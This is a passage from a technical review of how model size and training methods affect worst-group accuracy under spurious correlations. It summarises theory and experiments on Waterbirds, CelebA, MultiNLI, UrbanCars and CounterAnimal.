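With ERM and no noise features, the fitted score is

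$$\text{score}=\frac{2}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}}}\,x_{\mathrm{core}}+\ln\!\Big(\frac{n_{\mathrm{maj}}}{n_{\min}}\Big)\,a .$$

The second term arises because the attribute agrees with the label 19 times out of 20, and ln 19 is about 2.9. With σ_core = 1, the model correctly classifies a new minority example whose label is +1 only if its core number exceeds about 1.5. The average for such examples is 1, so the model gets 68% of them wrong. Reweighting makes agreement and disagreement equally common, so the logarithm becomes ln 1 = 0 and the spurious feature no longer affects the prediction.

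For the wide model, we can minimize the cost formula numerically, assuming σ²_noise is small enough that the terms counted only once are negligible.

| Core noise | Small model, reweighted | Small model, ERM | Wide model, either objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ_core = 1 | 16% | 68% | 79% |
| σ_core = 0.5 | 2% | 10% | 10% |

*Error on new minority examples, calculated for a 95% majority share and a noiseless spurious feature.*

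When the core feature is noisy, widening the model raises minority error by 63 points with reweighting but by only 11 with ERM, where the small model was already worse than guessing. With the cleaner core feature, widening the ERM model makes almost no difference. In this setup, width mainly cancels the benefit of reweighting.

For the settings of the 2020 simulation (a majority share of 90% and an average core feature with noise variance 1), the same calculation gives a minority error of 54% for a small ERM model and 58% for a wide model. Both fit the simulated results, which were above 48% for ERM at every size and around 55% for wide reweighted models.

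### A regression model in which ERM can get worse

The conclusion about ERM depends on the assumption, in the model of Sagawa and colleagues, that the core number is a noisy measurement of the label. The spurious number therefore adds information about the label beyond what the core number provides, so an ERM model of any size can predict the label better by using both.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, make the opposite assumption. Each input consists of a core vector *x* and a spurious vector *s*, each with *d* entries. For their results on linear regression, the label *g* is a linear function of *x* plus independent noise. The two vectors are correlated, but *s* has no further information about the label once *x* is known. They measure reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the core part of an input with an unrelated one, x̃,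 and asking whether the model's output still varies with the original label:

$$\mathcal C=\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x,s),\,g\big).$$

To test whether a classifier relies on the background, one can take a picture of a boat on blue water, replace the boat with a truck, and check whether the output still leans towards "boat". This measures reliance on the background more directly than worst-group error does.

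With more examples than input dimensions and no penalty on large weights, plain ERM with linear regression has an expected 𝒞 of zero, however strong the spurious correlation is, as long as it is not perfect. This is because the regression recovers the true weights apart from random error, and the true weights on *s* are zero.

A ridge penalty, which adds λ times the squared norm to the loss, changes this. The penalty is smaller when weight is spread over correlated inputs, so some of the weight moves from *x* to *s*. As λ grows, 𝒞 first rises and then falls back to zero, because a very strong penalty shrinks the whole output. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data, the λ with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where 𝒞 is positive and still rising. Tuning λ on data with the same correlation as the training set therefore selects a model that relies on the spurious feature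 to some extent.

They then replace the linear regression with a random-feature model that has *p* features, where *p* grows faster than the number of examples *n*. They prove that its predictions are nearly the same as those of a linear regression with a different ridge penalty:

$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}+\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda .$$

Here μ₁ measures how much of the activation function is linear, and μ̃² measures how much is not. The first term remains even when λ is zero, so a very wide model still behaves as if it had a penalty. Its reliance on the spurious feature is then generally above zero. In an experiment with *d* = 400, *n* = 2,000 and λ = 0, a random-feature model with the tanh activation learned the spurious correlation, but one with a nearly linear activation learned almost none of it.

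A small ERM model can thus avoid the spurious feature entirely while a very wide one relies on it, a contrast that the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues does not allow. But the first term of the formula does not contain *p*, so adding more features to a very wide model should make no further difference, while more training data should reduce the implicit penalty. The theorem covers only small and very wide models, not the widths in between. It also assumes a squared loss and an odd activation such as tanh, whereas the 2020 experiments used logistic regression and ReLU.

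The ridge penalty also has different roles in the two theories. In Bombari and Mondelli's regression model, a moderate penalty increases reliance on spurious features under ERM, whereas a strong penalty helped the wide reweighted models from 2020. These results are compatible because the regression model does not use reweighting.

Which assumption about the core feature better fits image data may depend on the network as much as on the photographs. A bird's appearance is enough to determine whether it is a waterbird, as Bombari and Mondelli's model requires. But the logistic regressions on Waterbirds use only the features that a frozen ResNet-18 extracts from the image, and these may well be a noisy measurement in Sagawa and colleagues' sense.

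Neither theory implies that width harms robustness in general. Sagawa and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were more robust to some other changes between training and test data. They argue that width does harm only when the data contain a feature that is easier to use in training than the core feature and that predicts the wrong label for some groups at test time.

### Can a different training method avoid the problem?

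The minimum-norm argument concerns one way of choosing among the perfect fits to the data. A training method that chose differently might avoid this argument's conclusion, but Wald and colleagues prove that in some cases no method can.

They consider training data from two environments, such as two hospitals. In each, the input is a label-dependent signal plus Gaussian noise:

$$x\mid y\sim\mathcal N\big(y\mu_c+y\theta\mu_s,\;\sigma^2I\big).$$

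The core direction μ_c is the same in every environment. The strength and sign of the spurious direction μ_s depend on θ, which is 1 in the first environment and has a different value in the second. A classifier's robust error is its highest error over all values of θ from −1 to 1.

Their theorem describes settings in which three things hold, each with probability at least 99%. First, classifiers that separate the training data exist and are easy to find. Second, a method that does not require separating the training data achieves a robust error as low as desired. Third, any classifier learned from the data that separates all the training examples with a margin above a chosen positive threshold has a robust error of at least 1/2. This threshold can be arbitrarily small, but the signal strengths and the number of dimensions have to be chosen to suit it.

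This happens even though using μ_c as the weight vector would separate the training data and ignore the spurious feature. In very high dimensions, a learning method has almost no information about μ_c except the training examples, so any useful weight vector is roughly a weighted sum of them. To give every example from the first environment a positive margin, the sum must put substantial weight on those examples, each of which contains μ_s as well as μ_c. If μ_s is strong enough, the resulting classifier depends on it at least as much as on μ_c. When θ = −1, the spurious signal then cancels or outweighs the signal from μ_c.

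Wald and colleagues note that the result can hold even if the environments are the same size. This requires θ in the second environment to be close to zero, so that the spurious feature is uninformative there but still predicts the label in the combined data. Group-balanced data have no such correlation, so the result does not conflict with the success of subsampling. The theorem covers a second environment in which the spurious feature is fully reversed, as it is for waterbirds on land, only if the first environment is more than 4,600 times larger, an even more extreme imbalance than Theorem 1 of Sagawa and colleagues requires.

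The method that succeeds in the proof has two stages. It first trains one classifier per environment, using half of that environment's data. It then uses the other half to combine the two classifiers' scores, under the condition that examples with label +1 get the same average score in both environments. The second stage adjusts only two numbers, so it can't fit every example, and the condition still has an effect. Last-layer retraining on held-out data works similarly.

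Wald and colleagues tested the same idea on Waterbirds with random features of a frozen ResNet-18. They added a penalty for differences in the false-negative rate between water and land backgrounds. In ordinary one-stage training, the penalty narrowed the difference for small models but stopped working at around 1,000 features, where the models began to fit all the training data. In two-stage training, it reduced the difference by an average of 20% regardless of the number of features. This pattern matches the one seen with reweighting, although the measure here is not worst-group error.

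### When the spurious feature is simpler

These arguments all concern linear models, or models that behave like them, in which the features are fixed before training. In a network trained from scratch, the noise in the core feature depends on training. The linear arguments therefore fit the 2020 Waterbirds experiments better than the CelebA ones.

Properties other than lower noise can also favour a spurious feature. In the toy problem of Bayat and colleagues, the spurious feature had an advantage because of its larger scale. Bombari and Mondelli find that a spurious feature has more influence when most of its variation lies along a few directions, as with a background that is mostly blue. They tested this on photographs of boats and trucks by whitening the backgrounds, which spreads their variation more evenly across directions. The more they whitened the backgrounds, the less both linear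 regression and random-feature models relied on them.

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studies features that differ in how hard they are to compute. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. In one task, the core feature is the product of ten of these numbers and the spurious feature is the product of four others. Neither feature has any noise, and the core feature determines the label exactly. By the count above, a model should always use the core feature, because it then has nothing to memorize.

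Qiu and colleagues nevertheless found that the spurious feature slowed learning of the core feature. The delay was longer when the spurious feature was simpler, and it grew sharply once the correlation passed a certain strength. In their main experiments, the network saw new examples at every step and eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the two features agreed 99% of the time. With a limited dataset, slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse overall performance.

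Those experiments used a two-layer network with a fixed width of 100 that never saw the same example twice, so it couldn't memorize anything. They therefore don't test whether width is harmful, but they suggest a second way it could be. On a fixed dataset, a wide network might memorize the minority before it has learned a difficult core feature, and once its training loss was near zero, it would learn little more. The outcome would then depend on how fast the network learns each feature and how many examples each feature misclassifies. Extra width could also help the network learn the core feature faster, so this account alone doesn't predict whether a wider network would do better or worse.

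## Fine-tuning experiments that vary the size of a pretrained model

A network trained only on Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 images from which to learn to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of them. A pretrained network already has features that help it recognise birds, and fine-tuning then adjusts all its weights on the biased data. Making a pretrained network larger could therefore have a different effect from widening one trained only on the biased data.

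### Pretrained and randomly initialized networks with ERM

Pham and colleagues studied training without group labels, so they used ERM throughout. They varied depth in ResNets, from 18 to 152 layers, and in VGG, an older family of image networks. They varied width in MobileNet, a family designed for small devices, and in four versions of ResNet-18, the narrowest with a quarter of the usual channels. For MultiNLI, they varied the depth and width of BERT, a language model. They started all of these networks from pretrained weights and also trained ResNets and BERT models from random weights.

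The image tasks were Waterbirds, hair colour on CelebA and a second CelebA task, in which the network predicts whether a person is wearing lipstick and the spurious feature is earrings. The worst group in the lipstick task, people with earrings but no lipstick, has 4,516 training images, over three times as many as the group of blond men in the hair colour task. Training continued until average training accuracy was at or near 100%. To check that the trends were stable, Pham and colleagues reshuffled the images between the training, validation and test sets, keeping each set's group proportions, and trained again.

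| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA, hair colour | CelebA, lipstick | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pretrained | error falls with size | flat | flat | error falls with size |
| random | flat | flat | flat | flat |

*Trend in worst-group test error as Pham and colleagues increased model size.*

Worst-group error did not clearly rise with size in any of these series. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152's worst-group error was "approximately 18.39%" lower than a pretrained ResNet-18's. Pham and colleagues do not say whether this difference is in percentage points or relative to the ResNet-18's error. If the ResNet-18's error were 50%, the ResNet-152's would be about 32% in the first case and 41% in the second.

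When models were trained from random weights, worst-group error stayed flat as model size increased. A randomly initialized ResNet-152 has as many parameters as a pretrained one, so the extra parameters alone are not enough to lower worst-group error on Waterbirds. The same is true of BERT on MultiNLI, where a shortage of data is less likely to explain the flat results because the training set has over 200,000 examples. Pretrained networks also had lower worst-group error than randomly initialized ones of the same architecture.

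Pham and colleagues also repeated the 2020 width series with ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group error fell as they added random features, then stayed at around 50% beyond 1,000. On the CelebA hair task, it fell slightly with width before levelling off. In the 2020 ERM control runs, worst-group error was high at every size, so the two teams' results agree when they use the same training objective.

The fine-tuned networks' absolute performance is less clear. In a comparison with group DRO, Pham and colleagues list worst-group accuracies for ERM of 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on CelebA. These numbers may be errors mislabelled as accuracies, because they are very close to the worst-group errors of 40.0% and 58.9% that Sagawa and colleagues got in 2019 when they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM.

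Another weakness is that all the networks in a series shared the same training settings. For example, every pretrained ResNet in the Waterbirds depth series used a learning rate of 0.0005 and 100 passes over the data. These settings may suit a ResNet-152 better than a ResNet-18, which would explain part of the trend. Shared settings may also have hidden a trend on CelebA.

An informal repetition gave similar results but did not settle the question. In *the effects of scale on worst-group performance* (2022), a set of public research notes that began as a course project, pretrained ResNets trained with ERM improved slightly with size on Waterbirds but showed no consistent improvement on CelebA. Each result was averaged over 11 random seeds, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference between the datasets. The notes suggest that poorly chosen hyperparameters may explain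 the CelebA result.

### Balancing the classes changes the trend

LaBonte and colleagues think the earlier conclusions were too pessimistic because Pham and colleagues did not balance the classes. Class imbalance alone can raise the error on groups such as blond men. Balancing reduces this problem, so any remaining effect of model size should be easier to see.

LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned five BERT models as well as the six ConvNeXt-V2 checkpoints. The BERT models ranged from 2 layers and 4.4 million parameters to 12 layers and 109 million parameters. They used ConvNeXt-V2 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT for CivilComments and MultiNLI. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and did not stop training early, because they wanted to measure overfitting. On CelebA, they trained for about three times the standard number of steps.

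The experiments compared ordinary training with three ways of balancing the classes: removing examples from the larger classes (subsetting), drawing examples from the smaller classes more often (upsampling), and weighting the loss on the smaller classes more heavily (upweighting).

With a suitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy generally rose with model size. LaBonte and colleagues report gains of up to 12% among models that interpolate and up to 40% among models that don't, apparently in percentage points. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as the models grew, and it fell most on CivilComments.

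On the image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, ConvNeXt-V2 kept improving well beyond the size at which it fitted all the training data. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy declined slightly after that point. LaBonte and colleagues don't know why CivilComments differs. They suggest that the image datasets may have a low spurious-core information ratio, the quantity that determined whether larger models did better or worse in the 2020 simulation, but did not measure it.

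The gain of up to 40% needs a different explanation from the others because it comes from MultiNLI, where the classes are already almost equal, so the models were trained with plain ERM. Pham and colleagues also found that larger pretrained BERT models do better on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI gain is evidence only that a large class imbalance can limit the benefit of scale, not that balancing is necessary for scale to help.

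BERT did not reach 100% training accuracy on MultiNLI at any size, but its average training accuracy rose with size. Some of the gain in worst-group accuracy therefore probably occurs because larger models learned the task better overall. LaBonte and colleagues' BERT models did interpolate CivilComments, so it can't be true of language datasets in general that models do not interpolate them at any scale. The paper draws that conclusion about realistic language datasets and says it makes scaling important for robustness.

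To compare their results with the earlier ones, LaBonte and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained ResNets of five sizes with and without class-balancing. On Waterbirds, balancing made the trend with size much more favourable. On CelebA, it greatly raised worst-group accuracy at every size but did not change the trend. Class imbalance therefore does not fully explain the lack of improvement with size on CelebA. The architecture seems to matter, since ConvNeXt-V2 did improve with size on the same task. The range of sizes may also matter, because the largest ResNet has about five times as many parameters as the smallest, while the largest ConvNeXt-V2 has 26 times as many as the smallest.

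LaBonte and colleagues chose the "appropriate" balancing method for each dataset by comparing worst-group accuracies. This complicates the claim about appropriate balancing, because a method that works badly for large models is then inappropriate by definition. However, they could usually make nearly the same choice without group labels. Selecting the method with the highest worst-class accuracy, which requires only class labels, led to the same choice on all three imbalanced datasets.

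### Why upsampling and upweighting fail in long training runs

On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting raised worst-group accuracy at first, but as training continued it fell until it was no better than with ordinary ERM. LaBonte and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. They observed it in ConvNeXt-V2 Base and BERT Base, the largest models in the two series. On CelebA, they also observed it in ResNets and in Swin Transformers, another family of image networks.

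They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class. Upsampling might cause this overfitting by repeating the group's images. On CelebA, a pass of 162,770 draws with upsampling includes each image of a blond person about 3.4 times on average and each image of a person without blond hair about 0.6 times. Blond men then make up 2.9% of the images drawn. Subsetting also raises their share to 2.9%, but every remaining image appears once per pass.

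The share of blond men is the same with both methods, so it can't explain why only upsampling leads to a collapse. The difference is that upsampling repeats the same 1,387 blond men and includes many more images of people without blond hair. This gives the network more chances to memorize the blond men and more majority examples to fit.

The maximum-margin argument from the 2020 theory also helps explain the collapse. Upweighting on CelebA multiplies the loss on blond people by 5.71, equivalent to subtracting about 1.7 from their margins. This has a strong effect early in training, when margins are small. LaBonte and colleagues trained until the loss was roughly 0.001, which corresponds to a margin of about 7. A shift of 1.7 matters less by then but is not negligible, so the argument probably accounts for only part of the collapse. However, it correctly predicts that accuracy should fall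 towards the level of ERM.

Upweighting is the method in these experiments closest to the reweighting that Sagawa and colleagues used in 2020, although it equalizes the classes instead of the groups. LaBonte and colleagues found that on CivilComments, the wrong balancing method could make worst-group accuracy collapse in large models. Pretraining therefore doesn't always prevent the kind of failure seen in the widening experiments.

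Subsetting avoids the collapse, but it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds because it discards most of the landbirds on water. To combine the benefits of subsetting and upsampling, LaBonte and colleagues propose mixture balancing, which removes examples from the larger class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, such as 3 to 1, and then upsamples the smaller class. It achieved worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on Waterbirds and 77.6% on CivilComments, better than any of the three simpler methods. On CelebA, subsetting remained the best, with 74.1%. Well-tuned early stopping also seems to reduce the collapse.

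Zhang's 2025 thesis, *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, reports the same collapse and the same benefit from mixture balancing on the four datasets. Zhang co-authored the 2024 study, so this is not independent confirmation. The thesis also analyzes last-layer retraining and attributes its success mainly to better group balance in the retraining data.

Balanced classes do not make the groups equally easy to classify. LaBonte and colleagues measured the spread of each group's representations by the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the group varies most. Within each class, this eigenvalue was at least as large for the minority group as for the majority group, except in one seed on CelebA. The class with the largest difference in spread between groups usually also had the largest difference in accuracy. This may be because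 a more widely spread group is harder to keep on the correct side of a linear boundary, but the evidence is only correlational. The study analysed one model size per dataset, so its results don't show whether the difference in spread grows or shrinks with scale.

### Language models that learn from a few hundred counterexamples

A network can fit its minority examples by memorizing them or by learning something from them that helps with new examples. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found evidence that pretrained language models can generalize from minority examples.

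The experiments used two tasks in which the spurious feature is word overlap between two sentences. The first is MultiNLI, where a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. The corresponding test set, HANS, contains sentence pairs built so that this often fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply that the manager saw the tourists. The second task is to recognise paraphrases in QQP, a collection of question pairs from Quora. Its counterpart to HANS is PAWS, which contains pairs made of the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

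Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters. They also fine-tuned the two sizes of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. Each result is an average over five seeds.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
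| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

*Accuracy in the experiments of Tu and colleagues.*

On HANS, the larger BERT was 8.9 points better than the smaller one, while on MultiNLI the difference was only 1.7 points. A general improvement at the task would probably not be so uneven, so the larger model seems to depend less on word overlap. The larger RoBERTa was 3.0 points better than the smaller one on HANS. On PAWS, however, neither size nor pretraining made a consistent difference. The largest model did worse than the smaller RoBERTa, though its results varied greatly between seeds (standard deviation 4.8 points).

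The models' success on HANS depends on counterexamples in the training data. MultiNLI contains 727 pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first but the second doesn't follow. Tu and colleagues removed the pairs without entailment that had the most word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples didn't lower their scores. RoBERTa-large seemed slightly less sensitive than the others to losing counterexamples, so scale and additional pretraining may reduce the number a model needs, though it still needs some.

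This also helps explain the results on PAWS, since QQP has only 247 training pairs of the relevant kind and the pattern is harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on 11,990 examples of each type, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching about 90% on PAWS. A larger pretrained model can learn from a small minority group if the pattern is simple enough, and the number of examples it needs depends on the task.

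These models continued to generalize while fitting the minority examples. As BERT-base trained on MultiNLI, its average accuracy on new data levelled off within about five passes, but its accuracy on new minority examples kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on the minority training examples took more than 15 passes to approach zero, and accuracy on new examples showed no sign of overfitting during that time. BERT-base reached 53.8% on HANS in the earlier work that Tu and colleagues cite, and 62.5% after their longer fine-tuning.

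Long training therefore helped the minority group here, but it hurt minority groups in the upsampling experiments on CivilComments and CelebA. Tu and colleagues did not upsample, and their minority examples share a grammatical pattern that a model can learn. Low training error on a minority group does not by itself show that a model has memorized the group's examples.

### Fine-tuning much larger language models

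The models in these studies have at most a few hundred million parameters, which is small by current standards. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, fine-tuned versions of Llama, a family of open language models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They planted spurious patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data for arithmetic problems, questions about a text and instructions with constraints.

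The experiments compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a given answer, with two methods that also use rejected answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) is a related method that also learns from preferences. In one of the question-answering tasks, the planted preferred answer was "no answer" whatever the text said.

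| Training method | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning | 44.2% → 12.2% | 48.2% → 13.3% | 47.2% → 7.0% |
| KTO | 28.2% → 21.9% | 29.7% → 6.9% | 34.1% → 31.2% |
| DPO | 26.7% → 26.9% | 31.3% → 25.0% | 34.8% → 33.3% |

*Accuracy on the "no answer" task as the share of planted examples rises from 10% to 90%, from Shuieh and colleagues.*

Of the models tested, the largest lost the most accuracy with supervised fine-tuning (40 points) but the least with KTO. Other tasks show different patterns. For example, when the preferred solutions to arithmetic problems all had answers between 1 and 5, supervised models of every size did better with 90% planted examples than with 10%, and the largest model gained the most.

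Shuieh and colleagues say that larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive. They trained only one model for each combination of size, dataset, method and share of planted examples, so they can't estimate how much results vary between runs. They also measured accuracy on the whole task, not on a group in which the spurious pattern points to the wrong answer. Training a model to reply "no answer" nine times out of ten may just teach it to refuse, which differs from relying on the background of a photograph. These experiments therefore can't show whether the trends on Waterbirds or MultiNLI hold for models of this size, but they show that the effect of scale can change with the training method.

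### What a larger checkpoint changes besides its size

Fine-tuning experiments can't easily separate the effect of extra parameters from that of better pretrained features. Varying only width, as Pham and colleagues did with ResNet-18, doesn't separate them either, because each width needs its own pretraining. Their randomly initialized networks remove the difference in pretraining, but they must learn the core feature from the biased data, so they don't show how extra parameters would affect a network that already has good features.

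A comparison of BERT and RoBERTa suggests that the quality of the features accounts for much of the gain. RoBERTa-base scored 11.6 points higher on HANS than BERT-base, which has the same architecture. It also outscored BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters. On this test, better pretraining helped more than the increase in size.

The other comes from the ResNets that LaBonte and colleagues trained with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, results improved with size even when they froze the pretrained network and trained only the last layer. Fine-tuning could not have improved the larger networks' features in these runs, so their advantage must already have been present after pretraining. It may come partly from the number of features, though, since the last layer receives 512 from a ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 but 2,048 from the three larger networks.

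*$A^2$* (2026) also reports a large increase on Waterbirds with self-supervised vision transformers, which learn from images without labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.7% at 21 million parameters to 92.8% at 1.1 billion.

Pretraining data can also include the target classes. ImageNet has dozens of categories for birds, including several waterbirds, but none for hair colour. A larger network that is better at ImageNet is therefore likely to be better at distinguishing the birds in Waterbirds, but its advantage on the CelebA task is less certain. This might explain why pretrained ResNets improve with size on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. It can't be the whole explanation, because ConvNeXt-V2 improved on CelebA after pretraining on the same categories.

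One way to reduce the confusion is to compare models of different sizes that had the same pretraining data. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares models pretrained on images and text, in 11 sets. Models within a set have the same model family, training data, image resolution and patch size, and differ only in the size of the image network. The larger network did better on ImageNet in 25 of the 26 comparisons within these sets. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was lower in 16 of the 26, with an average change of −0.56%. On UrbanCars, a dataset of cars with two spurious features, the average change in worst-group accuracy was −4.22%, but the results varied widely and were almost evenly split between gains and losses.

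More pretraining data, by contrast, was associated with higher worst-group accuracy on both datasets. The trends across published checkpoints may therefore be partly due to larger models having had more or better data. This explanation applies less to the ResNets and ConvNeXt-V2 models above, which all used ImageNet. But a larger network can learn better features even from the same data. To isolate the effect of the number of parameters, researchers would need to compare networks of different sizes with equally good features, perhaps by ending the larger network's pretraining early.

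Better features can raise worst-group accuracy without making a classifier ignore the spurious feature. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a linear model with one core feature and several spurious ones, where each feature's strength determines its influence on the prediction. If the core feature is intact and its strength exceeds the combined strength of the spurious features, the model classifies every group correctly, so worst-group accuracy is perfect even though the spurious features still affect every score.

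## Tests of large pretrained models without fine-tuning

Researchers can also test a pretrained model as released, without first training it on a biased dataset. In zero-shot classification with an image-text model such as CLIP, they write a caption for each class, and the model assigns the image to the class whose caption representation is closest to the image's. For a language model, they put a few worked examples in the prompt, followed by a new case.

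Neither test changes the model's weights, so there are no minority training examples for a larger model to memorize. A spurious correlation can come only from the pretraining data, where its strength is usually unknown, or from the prompt. These tests therefore can't directly confirm or refute the finding that widening a model on a fixed dataset raises worst-group error, but they can show whether larger released models are more easily misled by a background or an irrelevant word.

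### Image-text models on CelebA and UrbanCars

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* covers 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. It compares models that differ only in the size of the image network, and also reports how size relates to accuracy across all 194 models.

The UrbanCars images show a car and another object pasted onto a background. The classifier must distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. Both the background and the other object, which might be a traffic light or a cow, can point to the wrong type.

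| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of pretraining dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

*Rank correlations across the 194 models. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.*

Larger models tended to do better on CelebA, although this advantage disappeared in the comparisons that varied only the size of the image network.

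On UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 for cars whose background and co-occurring object both matched their type, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. For the size of the pretraining dataset, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.54, respectively. The study concludes that larger models seem to make better use of context, which helps only when the context matches the type of car.

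Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars is harder to interpret. Two models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%, respectively. A zero-shot classifier's predictions depend on the wording of its captions, and a model that matches images to the "country" captions too readily will misclassify urban cars on any background. Changing the caption templates raised the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak.

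### Animals on common and uncommon backgrounds

Earlier tests on photographs gave a more favourable result for large models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argued that the usual robustness benchmarks target the mistakes of networks trained on ImageNet and may miss those of CLIP. They built a test called CounterAnimal in four steps:

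- They collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations.
- They removed unclear or mislabelled photographs.
- They labelled the background of each remaining photograph by hand, for example as snow, grass or water.
- They ran a small CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background on which the model did best went into the easy set, and those with the background on which it did worst went into the hard set.

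The dataset contains 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The CLIP model used for the selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

Wang and colleagues found that the drop from easy to hard photographs was generally smaller for larger models. This pattern is clearest among models pretrained on LAION-2B, a dataset of about two billion image-text pairs from the web. Most of these models also appear in the study of 194 models, so we can compare the tests directly.

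| Image network | CounterAnimal, easy | CounterAnimal, hard | Drop (points) | Ratio of hard to easy error | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.75 | 81.1% | 67.2% |
| L | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.90 | 83.3% | 72.8% |
| H | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.88 | 84.4% | 48.8% |
| g | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.02 | 78.9% | 70.0% |
| bigG | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.85 | 87.6% | 78.4% |

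*Image-text models pretrained on LAION-2B, from smallest to largest. The error ratios are calculated from the accuracies of Wang and colleagues.*

The largest model was the most accurate on all three tests, but accuracy did not rise with every increase in size. Going from L to H reduced the drop on CounterAnimal but lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 24 points. All five models, without fine-tuning on CelebA's biased data, did far better on its worst group than the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned in 2019, which had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

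Larger models make fewer mistakes of every kind, which alone can narrow a gap measured in percentage points. The shrinking drop on CounterAnimal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they rely less on backgrounds. In relative terms, unusual backgrounds hurt the largest model at least as much as the smallest. The largest model's error rate was 1.85 times as high on hard photographs as on easy ones, and the smallest model's was 1.75 times as high.

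ResNets trained only on ImageNet show the same pattern, and their training data did not change with size. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-101, the drop shrank from 18.3 to 13.6 points, while the error ratio stayed at about 1.7. Wang and colleagues adjusted for overall accuracy differently, by comparing each model's hard-set accuracy with the level expected from its easy-set accuracy. Larger CLIP models still did better by that measure. The evidence that size reduces reliance on backgrounds therefore depends partly on how we adjust for overall accuracy.

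The way Wang and colleagues selected the photographs may also favour large models. The hard set contains the backgrounds on which one small CLIP model did worst, and models that resemble it are likely to share its mistakes. For this reason, Wang and colleagues left the small model's image network and pretraining dataset out of their scaling comparisons, but a very large model may still resemble it less than a medium-sized one. The selection could also help explain why an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 dropped by only 13.6 points, while OpenAI's CLIP model with the same type of network dropped by 19.1.

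### More pretraining data or better data

More pretraining data did not reliably reduce the drop on CounterAnimal. With the B/16 image network, the drop was 16.5 points for the model trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs and 20.0 points for the one trained on LAION-2B. With the larger L/14 network, the drops were 15.1 and 16.0 points.

Filtering the data seemed to help more. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are web datasets from which researchers removed low-quality pairs. L/14 models trained on them had drops of 9.4 and 10.2 points, respectively.

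These results seem to contradict the study of 194 models, in which pretraining dataset size predicted worst-group accuracy more reliably. However, that study included datasets with as few as 13 million pairs. Models trained on the smallest dataset scored only 3.8% on ImageNet, so they would have done badly on the worst group even without a spurious feature. Wang and colleagues compared only datasets of 400 million pairs or more. More data may help mainly until a model can recognise the classes well.

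The two studies' results agree on data quality. In the larger study, models trained on the filtered dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which is similar in size but unfiltered. The models also differed in architecture, so filtering may not account for the whole difference.

### How many errors come from the background?

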